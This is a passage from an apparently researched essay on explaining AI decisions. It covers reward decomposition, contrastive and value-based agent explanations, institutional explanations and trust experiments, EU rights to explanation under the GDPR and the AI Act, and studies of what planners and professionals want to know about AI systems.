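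Programs that learn by reinforcement need a different technique, because they have no list of weighted costs for each plan. Such a program learns to estimate the total future reward from each action it could take, and picks the action with the highest estimate. That single number doesn't show whether it combines a large gain with a large loss or a little of each. In reward decomposition, designers sort the rewards into types and the program learns a separate estimate for each. These add up to the total, *Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*), where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimate for action *a* in situation *s* and each *Q*<sub>c</sub> covers one type of reward. The user sees each type's estimate as a bar. This method would suit the appliance maker's scheduler, with one bar for shortages and another for set-ups. The bars are both kinds of explanation, since they are numbers from inside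 the program and also show what it is pursuing.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars with 124 people who had no training in AI. The participants watched a program play a simple strategy game and tried to predict 14 of its moves. After each prediction, one group saw only the move and its result. A second group also saw reward bars, a third saw heatmaps of what influenced the program's estimates, and a fourth saw both. At the end, all participants described how the program made decisions.

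Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. When Anderson and colleagues pooled everyone who had seen bars, with or without heatmaps, that half also did better than the rest. The bars also revealed that the program wrongly predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking the enemy. Eight participants noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the program behaved differently when it was close to dying had seen heatmaps. The experiment is better evidence for combining the two kinds of explanation than for choosing either.

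*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports a narrower test, in which participants judged which rewards a program preferred in a Pac-Man game and in simulated motorway driving. Reward decomposition helped participants make these judgements in both settings. Also showing them selected moments from the program's behaviour was no better overall than decomposition alone.

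### Agents that cite beliefs, desires and values

Some programs store their goals explicitly, so an explanation can cite them without relying on learned estimates. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent records its situation ("beliefs"), the goals it is pursuing ("desires") and the plans it has committed to ("intentions"). Its designers arrange the goals and plans in a tree, with broad goals at the top and single actions at the bottom.

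*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that fetches coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, get better free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or buy good coffee from a shop. Suppose the agent picks up its own staff card and a user asks why. The software goes up the agent's goal tree from that action and collects the goals above it, the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out others, and the preferences that decided between the remaining options. It then answers that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, knew that a staff card was available and that Ann was out, preferred its own card to a colleague's, and preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

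The full answer is long for such a simple choice. People often have a particular alternative in mind when they ask why, so Winikoff extended the method to questions of the form "why X instead of Y?" The software drops any goal that both actions would have served and keeps the parts that distinguish them. If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer has only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, these contrastive answers stayed about the same length even when the full answers grew beyond ten parts.

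Winikoff then ran an online experiment and analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered the trust questions inconsistently. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions.

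Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both machines, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In two of the six scenarios, they also made people more confident that the machine had acted correctly, and in one they made people more confident of their own understanding. Ratings of quality and level of detail didn't differ. People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, with no significant difference in the others. Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the machine was right than people who got no explanation.

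This result isn't evidence for goal-based explanation, because the explanations that cited goals were trusted less. In all six scenarios, the full versions cited goals and beliefs, the contrastive versions cited only beliefs, and neither cited a preference between options. When the robot mixed the batter by hand, for example, the full version cited the lack of a mixer and two goals, making the mix and making pancakes. The contrastive version kept only the missing mixer. The full versions may have been trusted less only because they were longer. Any reader could also guess the goals they cited, just as the factory's customers would learn little from "we want to make parts". A goal seems worth citing when it competes with another, and Winikoff's scenarios didn't test that.

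In one of the split results, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer was that it had a spatula. The software treated the question as why the robot didn't toss the pancake, so it left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves, which the factory planner can do by asking why the optimiser chose B instead of A.

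### Arguments from duties and rationales chosen by value

The coffee example gives no reason for the agent's preference for its own card. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) bases preferences on duties, using the example of a robot that assists an elderly person. The robot has seven duties, including preventing harm to the patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. For each available action, a decision tree converts the current situation into a score on every duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A "principle" then compares actions two at a time. It consists of one or more sets of minimum differences, and one action is preferable to another if the differences between their scores meet every minimum in at least one set.

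Suppose the patient refuses her medicine. In this invented scoring, warning her that the robot will notify a supervisor scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on autonomy, while leaving her alone scores −1 and +1. If the principle prefers an action that is at least 2 points better on harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy, the robot should give the warning. Liao and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal argument. The argument for each action rests on the assumption that its ethical consequences are acceptable, and a preferable action provides an argument against that assumption. The explanation for the warning is that the argument for leaving her alone is defeated and the argument for warning her is not. Her family can then object to the scores, or to the principle that allowed such a large loss of autonomy.

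Even a short argument may contain more than the listener needs or the speaker wants to reveal. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents Exanna, a framework in which software agents use values to decide what to leave out when they justify their behaviour to each other. In one example, Bella doesn't wear a mask at the office because the surroundings are safe and masks aggravate her eczema. The safe surroundings are enough to satisfy her colleague Alice, who cares about health, so Bella needn't mention her eczema. An Exanna agent collects the learned rules behind its action and deletes any private detail that is unrelated to its own values or the listener's. The listener adds the remaining details to its beliefs, works out what it would have done, and accepts the rationale if it arrives at the same action.

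Tzeng and colleagues simulated societies of 200 agents, half of which valued only freedom and half only health. Agents accepted 60 per cent of the rationales in the Exanna society, compared with 58 per cent in societies whose agents shared all their information or all the rules behind their decisions. Exanna agents also withheld a quarter of their private information, while the others withheld almost none, and their average payoff was 0.70, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 for the others. The gain in acceptance is statistically significant but small, and no human read the rationales. The agents also knew each other's values, which people often have to guess.

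More worryingly, an Exanna agent that values freedom leaves out the risk of infection when it gives reasons to another agent that values freedom. This protects privacy and avoids clutter, but it could also keep two like-minded people from discussing the fact they most need to discuss. A factory that explained schedules to its sales staff only in terms of punctuality would have the same problem. Goal-based explanations should cover the objectives that were outweighed as well as those the listener already favours, as the template used by Sukkerd and colleagues does.

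### Whose values count

The main objection to all these methods is that stakeholders' values conflict, so somebody has to choose which values count. The factory's sales manager wants punctual orders, the maintenance supervisor wants fewer changeovers, and the operators want predictable shifts. An explanation that cites "our priorities" presents one side's view as everybody's. Kasirzadeh notes that a system's designers usually have far more power over it than the people it affects do. Buchholz's account doesn't resolve the conflict, because it takes the ends as given and covers only which means suit them. Freiesleben and König would dismiss explanations that serve morally questionable purposes, which leaves open who decides what is questionable.

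The software doesn't remove the choice either. Sukkerd and colleagues' planner starts with fixed weights. Liao and colleagues' robot learns its principle from cases in which ethicists agree. That is a reasonable place to start, but those cases give little guidance when ethicists disagree. It also means that ethicists, rather than patients, decide how much autonomy a patient should lose. Formal argumentation can at least represent a conflict. Liao and colleagues give the textbook example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, there is an argument for each conclusion, and each defeats the other. A cautious program accepts neither, which reflects the conflict accurately but doesn't produce a decision when one is needed, such as a factory's schedule.

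Supporters of goal-based explanation can reply that the conflict predates the explanation. The plant had already sided with the sales manager against the maintenance supervisor when it set the penalty for a late hour at 10 points. Explaining the schedule with a feature chart instead would not change that weight, and fewer people would know about it.

They can also reply that people who disagree about values often agree about what to do. If the sales manager puts a late hour at 10 points and the maintenance supervisor puts it at 6, both should choose B, even if C were available. Only someone who puts it below 3.75 would prefer A to B. An explanation that includes this threshold lets people at the plant focus their meeting on the disagreements that affect the schedule.

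Some disagreements will remain, and averaging is a poor way to deal with them. The average of the planner's 3 and the sales manager's 10 is 6.5, which selects B just as 10 does and hides that the planner's weight favors A. It would be more honest to report that B is best by the sales manager's weight, that A is best by the planner's, and that the plant used the sales manager's. Kasirzadeh would go further and let the people a system affects help judge its explanations and the values behind them. That would give the operators a say, but it would not determine what the plant should do when they and the customers want different things. Somebody with the authority to do so must set the weight, and a planner who wants to challenge the figure of 10 needs to know who that is.

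## The case for explaining the rules and people behind the system

At the factory, the planner who objects to the 10-point penalty might get this answer: "The operations director set it in January, after hearing from sales and maintenance. An outside engineer tests the predictor every quarter. You can overrule any schedule, and if a recommended one goes wrong, the director is responsible." From this institutional explanation, the planner learns where to take the objection and who has checked the system. It leaves out queues and Shapley values, and it doesn't settle whether schedule B is a good idea.

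Some researchers think most people need an explanation of the rules and people behind an AI system, because that is what they already rely on when they use technology they don't understand. *Social Explainability of AI*, by Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, points out that most of us board planes without knowing the pilot or much about how planes work, and let certified surgeons operate on us without understanding the operation. For centuries, people had to choose a surgeon by personal acquaintance. Today they can rely on a stranger because regulators and professional bodies oversee the surgeon's work. Kroeger and colleagues take this account of trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens and propose explaining AI the same way, by describing the institutions around a system instead of its algorithm.

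The passenger can do without technical knowledge only because other people have it, and her confidence depends on their work even if she has never heard of it. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe this work for safety-critical software of the kind used in aviation. Developers define the safety requirements at the start, refine them at each stage and verify that the finished system meets them. Where there is a formal regulator, published standards set out what developers must do to get approval.

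### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Kroeger and colleagues borrow a model from research on organisations, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), which gives three grounds for considering somebody trustworthy. Ability means competence at the job, benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, and integrity means keeping to principles that the person accepts. For example, the exams a surgeon has passed are evidence of ability. The duty to put patients first is relevant to benevolence, and the threat of losing a licence for falsifying records gives patients some reason to expect integrity.

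An AI system has ability if it does what it is supposed to do. Kroeger and colleagues connect benevolence with the application's purposes, and integrity with the values behind its development and use. They argue that technical explanations typically cover only ability.

Suppose the factory's predictor also used the times when operators badge in and out. A feature chart could show that badge times raise the predicted risk of a late order. The operators would probably also want to know whether managers use the badge data to decide whom to dismiss, and whether managers will keep a promise to delete it after a month. The first question is about benevolence and the second about integrity, and analyzing the predictor could not answer either. Better accuracy might even make the operators trust the system less, if they think managers will use it against them.

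A feature chart isn't very good evidence of ability either, because it doesn't show how often the estimates are right. The operators would need test results to know that, and a reason to believe whoever ran the tests.

### An experiment with online advertisements

Kroeger and colleagues began by asking people what they wanted to know. They held four workshops with 24 members of the public, whose average age was 24. Each group picked AI systems to think about, such as the voice assistant Alexa, face recognition or online advertising. Participants then had ten minutes to write down what they would like someone to explain, technical or not. Five themes recurred across the groups:

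- what the system knows about its user and what data it collects
- how well the data is protected
- how effective the system is and whether it is prone to mistakes
- whether the explanations themselves are reliable and understandable
- which laws govern AI, and who controls it

The researchers turned some of these themes into explanations of targeted online advertisements, a familiar use of AI that people can judge without expertise. They wrote four versions of the explanation for each of three advertisements (roofing, project management and electronics).

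| Version | What participants read |
| --- | --- |
| Technical | Five features with percentages, such as "Relevance to offline activity is 30%", and a statement that the total score was high |
| Certification | "This ad generation AI has been certified by the Information Commissioner's Office" (the UK's data protection regulator) |
| Disclosure | The advertisement appeared because of an earlier search, for example for carpentry tools; the data "will only be stored for 24 hours" and will serve no other purpose |
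| Integrity | "We value your right to privacy", followed by a promise not to pass on the data |

The last three versions were the "social" ones, but some of their texts also contained a little technical information. All three disclosure texts, one certification text and one integrity text mentioned an earlier search. Kroeger and colleagues classed these five as "combined" and the other four as purely social. Each combined text had one sentence about search history, and no text included both a social statement and the full list of percentages.

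The main study had 350 participants from the UK, aged 18 to 77. Of these, 18 per cent rated their own digital skill as satisfactory, 46 per cent as good and 36 per cent as excellent. Most saw either three social explanations, drawn at random from the nine, or the three technical ones, while 40 saw both sets. After each advertisement, they scored two statements from 0 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement): "I am confident in the system" and "I like using the system for decision making". The average of the two scores was the measure of trust.

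Across all participants, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust. Its effect depended on digital skill (p < 0.001 for the interaction). The technical version produced the highest trust among people who rated their skill excellent, and the lowest trust in the study among those who rated it satisfactory. Trust in the social and combined versions varied much less with skill. In the middle skill group, trust differed little between versions.

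In a second analysis, Kroeger and colleagues left out the technical version and compared the social texts with each other. Texts that added the technical sentence about search history earned more trust than purely social ones, and the increase was significant for both the certification text (p = 0.005) and the integrity text (p = 0.045). The choice between certification, disclosure and integrity made no clear difference. Since even a small amount of technical information made the social texts more trusted, the result weakens the case for replacing such information with reassurance. Kroeger and colleagues suggest giving every user the social part and letting each decide how much technical detail to add.

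The most skilled participants trusted the technical version more than the combined one, but the combined one gave them far less technical detail, so the result doesn't show that they disliked social information. An explanation with both the percentages and the promise might have done best, but nobody tested one.

The experiment has other limits, many of which Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge. The differences were small, and average trust was 2.32, below the middle of the scale. Everyone received some explanation, so the study can rank the versions but can't show that any of them raised trust above the level for an advertisement with no explanation. A scale of two statements is crude, and the second fits advertisements badly, since few people use them to make decisions. The researchers also couldn't measure reliance, because participants had no chance to use the system again. Little is at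 stake in an advertisement for roofing, and people may want something different from a system that affects their medical treatment. Participants rated their own skill, and all were comfortable enough online to take paid surveys. The lowest group had only about 62 members, who considered their skill satisfactory, not poor.

The most serious problem is that the versions told people different things. The technical text was longer, which may have put some readers off. It also revealed that the advertiser used users' location, searches and offline activity, and it did not mention protecting the data. The social texts revealed less and were mostly reassuring. A participant who worried about privacy could have distrusted the technical version because of the tracking it disclosed, rather than because it was technical. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to disclose the same tracking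 in every version. The experiment offers suggestive evidence about which texts suit which readers, but pooled evidence from many studies is needed to judge whether explanations raise trust in general.

### Why a rule is acceptable and who answers for it

People also want explanations for reasons other than trust. Someone who has lost a job or a loan may want to know whether the decision was justified. McDermid and colleagues point out that technical methods don't provide that justification. They can show that a feature had a large weight, but the feature got that weight because it helped the model predict accurately in training, which doesn't by itself justify using it to make decisions about people.

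A neural network rejected Nora, the imagined job applicant, partly because of her short stays in earlier jobs. Data on past employees may show that people like her tended to leave sooner. But only the people who commissioned, built and approved the system can explain why that should decide who gets the job and tell her who could make an exception.

McDermid and colleagues conclude that people, as well as systems, are answerable for decisions made during development. Their examples include a driverless car, whose developers may accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer pedestrians. Developers also choose the training data, and should be able to explain whether it covers every kind of road junction in the country where the car will drive. If the car hits somebody at an unusual junction, a heatmap may help establish what its cameras missed. The injured person will also want to know who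 decided that the data was good enough, which regulator approved the car and which company vouched for it.

Institutional explanations overlap here with goal-based ones, but they can also give people a reason to accept a rule they disagree with. "A late hour carries a 10-point penalty because we value punctuality" gives the operators a reason, which they may reject. If they also learn that their representatives agreed to the figure and can reopen it next quarter, they might accept the schedule while still thinking 10 is too high, because they had a say and will have another. But approval doesn't make a bad rule acceptable. If a lender's board had approved the illegal use of gender, telling the applicant so would help her identify whom to sue and who owes her a justification, but it wouldn't provide that justification.

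### What European law requires

A dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract led the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to rule on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, though, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this finding then asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

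The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, and how. Just sending her an algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't concise or intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

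The Court asked for the principles "actually applied", which made faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible story about her finances would not meet it, and neither would the explanation from the lender in Martens and colleagues' example, which hid its use of gender.

A company can't escape the duty just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Similarly, passengers can't inspect an aircraft themselves, so a qualified body does it.

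The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, those listed in Annex III, except under critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system.

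| | GDPR, after the judgment in C-203/22 | Article 86 of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | An algorithm on its own is not an adequate explanation | No mention |
| Procedure | The procedure and principles the company actually applied, including which personal data it used and how | "The role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" |
| Main elements of the decision | No separate requirement, though the effect of different data may be worth stating | "The main elements of the decision taken" |

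Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It should matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern cases without meaningful human involvement. If a recruiter had turned Nora down on the network's advice, she could ask how much the recruiter relied on it, which is a question about the institution as much as the model. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

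Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It kept that date but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody owes an explanation under Article 86. The Commission had told member states to expect this gap while the postponement was still a proposal, in a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

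Even after December 2027, the right will have gaps. Under the amended Act, operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt unless the design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk. A lender that kept an old scoring model unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86, though not the GDPR. The Act also exempts some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that only perform a preparatory task, and an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc warns that operators may argue theirs is one of them. The factory's optimiser probably falls outside the list because it ranks schedules, not people. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the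 list covers employment, so it would probably cover a system that chose which of the factory's operators to promote.

These laws support part of the institutional case. Under both, explanations are meant to help people challenge decisions without having to read code. But the certification sentence from the advertising experiment would satisfy neither law, because it doesn't say which data the system used or what the decision was based on. Neither law requires the company to show that its rule is a good one, so a customer who objects to the rule has to use the explanation to make her own case against it.

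### Promises, certificates and deserved trust

One objection is that an untrustworthy company can print a promise as easily as an honest one. In the advertising experiment, the advertisements were the same whatever participants had searched for, so a text that cited someone's search for carpentry tools could be true only by coincidence. Participants also couldn't check the certificate or the promise about their data. They still gave these texts trust scores, but the scores don't show whether a real system with the same texts would have deserved them.

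Kroeger and colleagues accept that winning trust doesn't necessarily reflect trustworthiness, and that explanations can win over people who would not trust the system if they fully understood it. They say anyone who uses social explanations must keep this difference in mind, especially when the stakes are high. They also call for a reliable way to assess when people should trust an AI system, and for longer studies in which users live with the consequences. This is candid, but it doesn't answer the objection. Elsewhere, they suggest that sophisticated technical explanations for the general public may be futile if social statements are "acceptable and appropriate to gain user trust", a standard that a dishonest company would gladly adopt.

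A better reply is that technical explanations have the same weakness. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will trust a system without justification if its explanations look more rigorous and complete than they are. A heatmap that does no better than random pixels is an example. The remedy is also similar. Engineers can test a heatmap by blanking out pixels, and a journalist or a trade union can test a certificate by asking who issued it, which version of the system it covers, what the inspectors examined and whether they have ever refused anyone. "Certified by the regulator" gives readers almost nothing to check. The factory's answer gave its planner more to check, because it named a person, a tester and a schedule of tests.

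Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, take the objection further. They agree that people's trust in an AI system also depends on the institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms around it, and for that reason they distrust certificates and checklists as ways to produce trust. An organisation can use them to claim ethical legitimacy without changing its practices or giving up any power, which critics call "ethics washing". They add that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may be rational to distrust a system that complies with every rule. On this view, the operators whose colleague once lost a job because of badge data don't need a better explanation of the factory's privacy policy. Amugongo and colleagues want developers to work with affected communities over the long term, and to document whom they consulted and how those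 people's values entered the system. Their paper illustrates the proposal with examples from healthcare and education but doesn't test whether it leads to better-placed trust.

The comparison to aircraft also has a weakness. Passengers can rely on aviation's institutions partly because they have a long record and because the pilot is on the plane too, whereas a lender doesn't share the applicant's risk. The institutions for AI are also much less developed. McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing standards gave no basis for assuring machine-learning systems, whose developers repeatedly train and adjust a model instead of building it to a fixed specification. Five years later, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A company that tells customers to trust its AI as they would trust an airliner is asking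 them to rely on inspections that, in many fields, nobody yet knows how to carry out.

Those inspections also need an explanation of how the model works. An outside engineer who tested only the predictor's accuracy would have missed the Friday rule until it began to cause errors. The planner can leave the closer examination to the engineer, as a passenger does, but the certificate gives little assurance unless the engineer has done it.

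## Do users need to know how the model works?

Once an outside engineer has examined the factory's predictor and optimiser, the planner may have no reason to look inside either. Kroeger and colleagues suspect the same is true of most of the public, although the most digitally skilled people in their experiment trusted the technical text most.

Researchers have mostly studied this question by asking people what they want, which measures stated preference. To show that users need the information, they would have to give it to some users, withhold it from others, and find that the second group did the job worse. Preference and need can differ. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88 per cent of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Yet half the participants trusted false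 diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. People can also need information they never ask for. For example, a planner who had no idea that the predictor followed a Friday rule would not ask about it.

### Eleven planners in one team

*Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of all 11 production planners in the team responsible for a large manufacturer's German plants. The company wants to replace a simple planning program whose schedules the planners correct by hand every day. The survey covered two tasks for an AI system. In the first, a delivery fails to arrive and the system has to repair a schedule inside the "frozen zone", the next three to ten days of production. In the second, the system plans the order of later jobs, including those for the day that will enter the frozen zone next.

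| Question | What the 11 planners answered |
| --- | --- |
| Would you trust a repaired schedule without further information? | Six would not |
| Would you trust a daily plan without further information? | Eight would not |
| What information would be enough for a repair? | All accepted good ratings on the relevant objectives, with a description of the schedule and reasons for the ratings |
| Would you trust the system with repairs if it had done them well in the past? | Nobody said yes outright; one said no; three wanted descriptions of its solutions; seven also wanted to know how it found them |
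| Do you want a detailed description of the algorithms? | Eight did |
| How long should the information about the search be? | Nine chose a tooltip, two chose half a page |

The answers look contradictory. Everyone on the team accepted ratings with reasons in place of full transparency, but most also wanted a detailed description of the algorithms, and most wanted very little text about the search. The last two groups must overlap, because if eight people asked for the description and nine for a tooltip, at least six asked for both.

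Most likely, the planners were thinking of different decisions. A planner deciding whether to accept a repaired schedule needs to know how it scores on matters such as stock and set-up costs, and why. A planner deciding whether to rely on the program at all may want to know how it works, but can learn that once, from a manual or a training session. The tooltip only limits what appears on the screen every day. One planner similarly suggested that the system log a full description of its search, for use in documentation and debugging, without displaying it. Most planners also preferred illustrations and abstract examples to a very detailed account of each step, so probably few of them wanted equations. People can also want information they could manage without, especially when they only have to tick a box to ask for it.

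Heider and colleagues had expected the planners not to want to understand the algorithmic details, but the eight requests for a detailed description count against this. Most of the answers fit their conclusion that planners don't need full information about the search. The answers about past performance count against the hope that a good record will make explanations unnecessary.

For daily planning, the company expects to use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate schedules and keeps the better ones. It stops when its computing time runs out, possibly before finding the best schedule. If it found its recommendation in the last few seconds, a longer run might well find a better one. Ten of the 11 planners wanted to know when the recommendation was found, two of them every time and eight at least when it was found near the end. Planners can act on this information about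 the program's computations without training in algorithms.

For repairs, the researchers already have a solver that can guarantee the best schedule under its assumptions. Running it for longer would not improve the schedule, so a planner who doubts the result should question the assumptions, which are sometimes wrong because the company's databases are incomplete. Only four planners wanted explanations of a schedule to include the assumptions behind it, though six wanted them in explanations of the search. These preferences may be a poor guide to what planners need, since a wrong assumption can make a supposedly optimal schedule useless. The most popular content, with eight votes, was the reason for choosing a schedule that breaks a constraint. Giving that reason means explaining a trade-off, much like the comparison between schedules A and B.

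Because the survey covered the whole team, it is a good basis for designing that team's software, but it is much weaker evidence about planners elsewhere. If the 11 were a random sample from a large population, eight requests out of 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 39 to 94 per cent. The two tasks differed by only two planners, six against eight. The planners were also predicting their reactions to a system that the company had not yet rolled out, while researchers from the company and the university were available to answer questions. Heider and colleagues acknowledge that only trials of working versions could settle which explanations help.

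### Supervisors who ignored good advice

When an AI system gives advice without reasons, people may ignore it, as happened at a large carmaker's factory. Painted car bodies there wait in a buffer of up to 27 lines, each with room for 15, and a supervisor decides which body goes to final assembly next. If too many cars that are hard to assemble arrive in a row, the whole line can stop. Developers trained an AI agent in a simulation to recommend the next car, rewarding it for producing more cars and penalizing it for breaking the supervisors' rules of thumb. Its simulated results were significantly better than those of the factory's past decisions. But after it went into use, supervisors tended to ignore its recommendation whenever it differed much from their own choice, which was the only time it could have improved the outcome.

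Some of the developers later analysed what had gone wrong. They considered whether supervisors lacked the information to judge the system's quality or help improve it, but thought the best explanation was that supervisors were responsible for their decisions. If production stops, a supervisor who followed a rule of thumb can defend the decision, while one who followed the agent can only tell management that the computer recommended it.

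On this analysis, the supervisor needs to know why the car the agent recommends is a better choice than the one the supervisor had in mind. The factory could run its simulation once for each car and compare the consequences. For example, the supervisor's choice might make a stoppage more likely, or leave a car in the buffer that blocks others behind it. The supervisor could still reject the recommendation, perhaps because a workstation is short of staff that day, which the simulation doesn't include. The neural network's decision criteria would matter less, though the developers allow that supervisors might also benefit from some general knowledge of the model, such as which mixes of cars it tends to handle badly.

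The supervisors' behaviour is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because they turned down advice that was probably good. The diagnosis of why they did so is less certain, since it rests on informal conversations and reasoning about what a supervisor would want. The developers hadn't tested whether supervisors would follow the agent if they saw the comparison. Some may have disliked taking advice from software, and some may have known things that the simulation left out. The case shows that good average performance wasn't enough to get the system used, but it doesn't establish which explanation, if any, would have persuaded supervisors to use it.

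### Professionals who asked about the data

Hoffman and colleagues expected all 18 professionals they interviewed to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Four didn't care or didn't need to know how the AI works. Only three said explicitly that they wanted to know, even though the consent form had introduced AI systems as "black boxes" whose inner workings people can't see, which might have encouraged interviewees to ask.

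Six people sometimes wanted a technical "deep dive", for instance to find out why a system makes certain kinds of errors. One of the six also said they didn't care much about the details of algorithms and had never needed to understand them. Hoffman and colleagues attribute such contradictions to differences in people's skills, roles and immediate goals.

Questions about data were more common than questions about inner workings. About two-thirds of the interviewees wanted to know about the data or to see how the system responded to other inputs. They asked what data the developers had used for training, whether it was biased, and whether it matched the situation where they would use the system. If the factory's planner had known how the clerks recorded late deliveries, they might have guessed the Friday rule without seeing the model's parameters. This kind of information doesn't fit neatly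 on either side of the debate, because it describes neither what the model computes nor the plant's goals.

Many interviewees also preferred to find things out for themselves. They changed an input to see what happened, compared the system's answer with their own analysis, or sat with a developer and asked basic questions. They were more interested in how a system behaves in general, especially where it starts to fail, than in why it made one particular decision, which is what a SHAP chart for a single order would explain.

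The interviewees aren't typical users, though. All had postgraduate degrees and were mid-career or later. Only four described themselves as end-users, and that wasn't their main role at the time. They often talked about what other people need, so the interviews are better evidence about developers and technical managers than about machine operators or loan applicants.

### Causes, purposes and counterfactuals

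Gyevnar and colleagues compared kinds of explanation directly, using traffic animations. Fifty-four people each watched seven of 14 short scenes and explained what a blue car did. One prompt asked how the scene had influenced the car (mechanistic), another why it chose these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose), and a third what changes to the scene would make it act differently (counterfactual). Another 382 people rated the resulting 986 explanations, each judging 13 explanations of one scene. Quality was measured by averaging three five-point ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed an explanation was.

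| Kind of explanation | Quality, compared with counterfactual | Trust, compared with counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic | +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14) | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Purpose | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |

The differences are small, with almost none between mechanism and purpose explanations. Explanations of the same kind differed far more from each other. For one scene, a purpose explanation that cited traffic laws and pedestrian safety averaged 4.8, while "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06. The quality of the writing apparently mattered much more than which prompt the writer had answered.

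Gyevnar and colleagues put more weight on the finding that raters gave higher quality marks to explanations they thought referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever prompt had produced them. Perceived reference to purpose was the best predictor of quality they found. However, the same people judged both the purpose and the quality of each text, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on both. Nearly three-quarters of the texts also mixed at least two kinds of explanation. The result is therefore a reason to include purposes in an explanation, but it only weakly supports leaving out causes.

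It provides no evidence about whether people want to see inside a model. "Mechanistic" here meant causes in the traffic scene, such as pedestrians at a crossing or a sharp bend. No participant read an explanation of the model's internals, such as one citing the output of the car's pedestrian detector. Telling half of the writers that the car drove itself made no significant difference to how people rated their explanations.

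Counterfactual explanations have done better elsewhere. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which a program judged whether someone was over the drink-driving limit. People were more satisfied when told that the person would have been under the limit after three units than when told that five units had put them over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals suit simple systems, while people tend to think of a self-driving car as an agent with goals.

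The most useful kind of explanation may also depend on who receives it. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study that used clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations of an AI diagnosis, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. This may be because patients want to know what would have to change to get a different result. In medicine, "mechanistic" can also refer to how a disease works or how the software does, so preferring mechanistic explanations doesn't necessarily mean wanting to know how the model works.

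### What clinicians ask for

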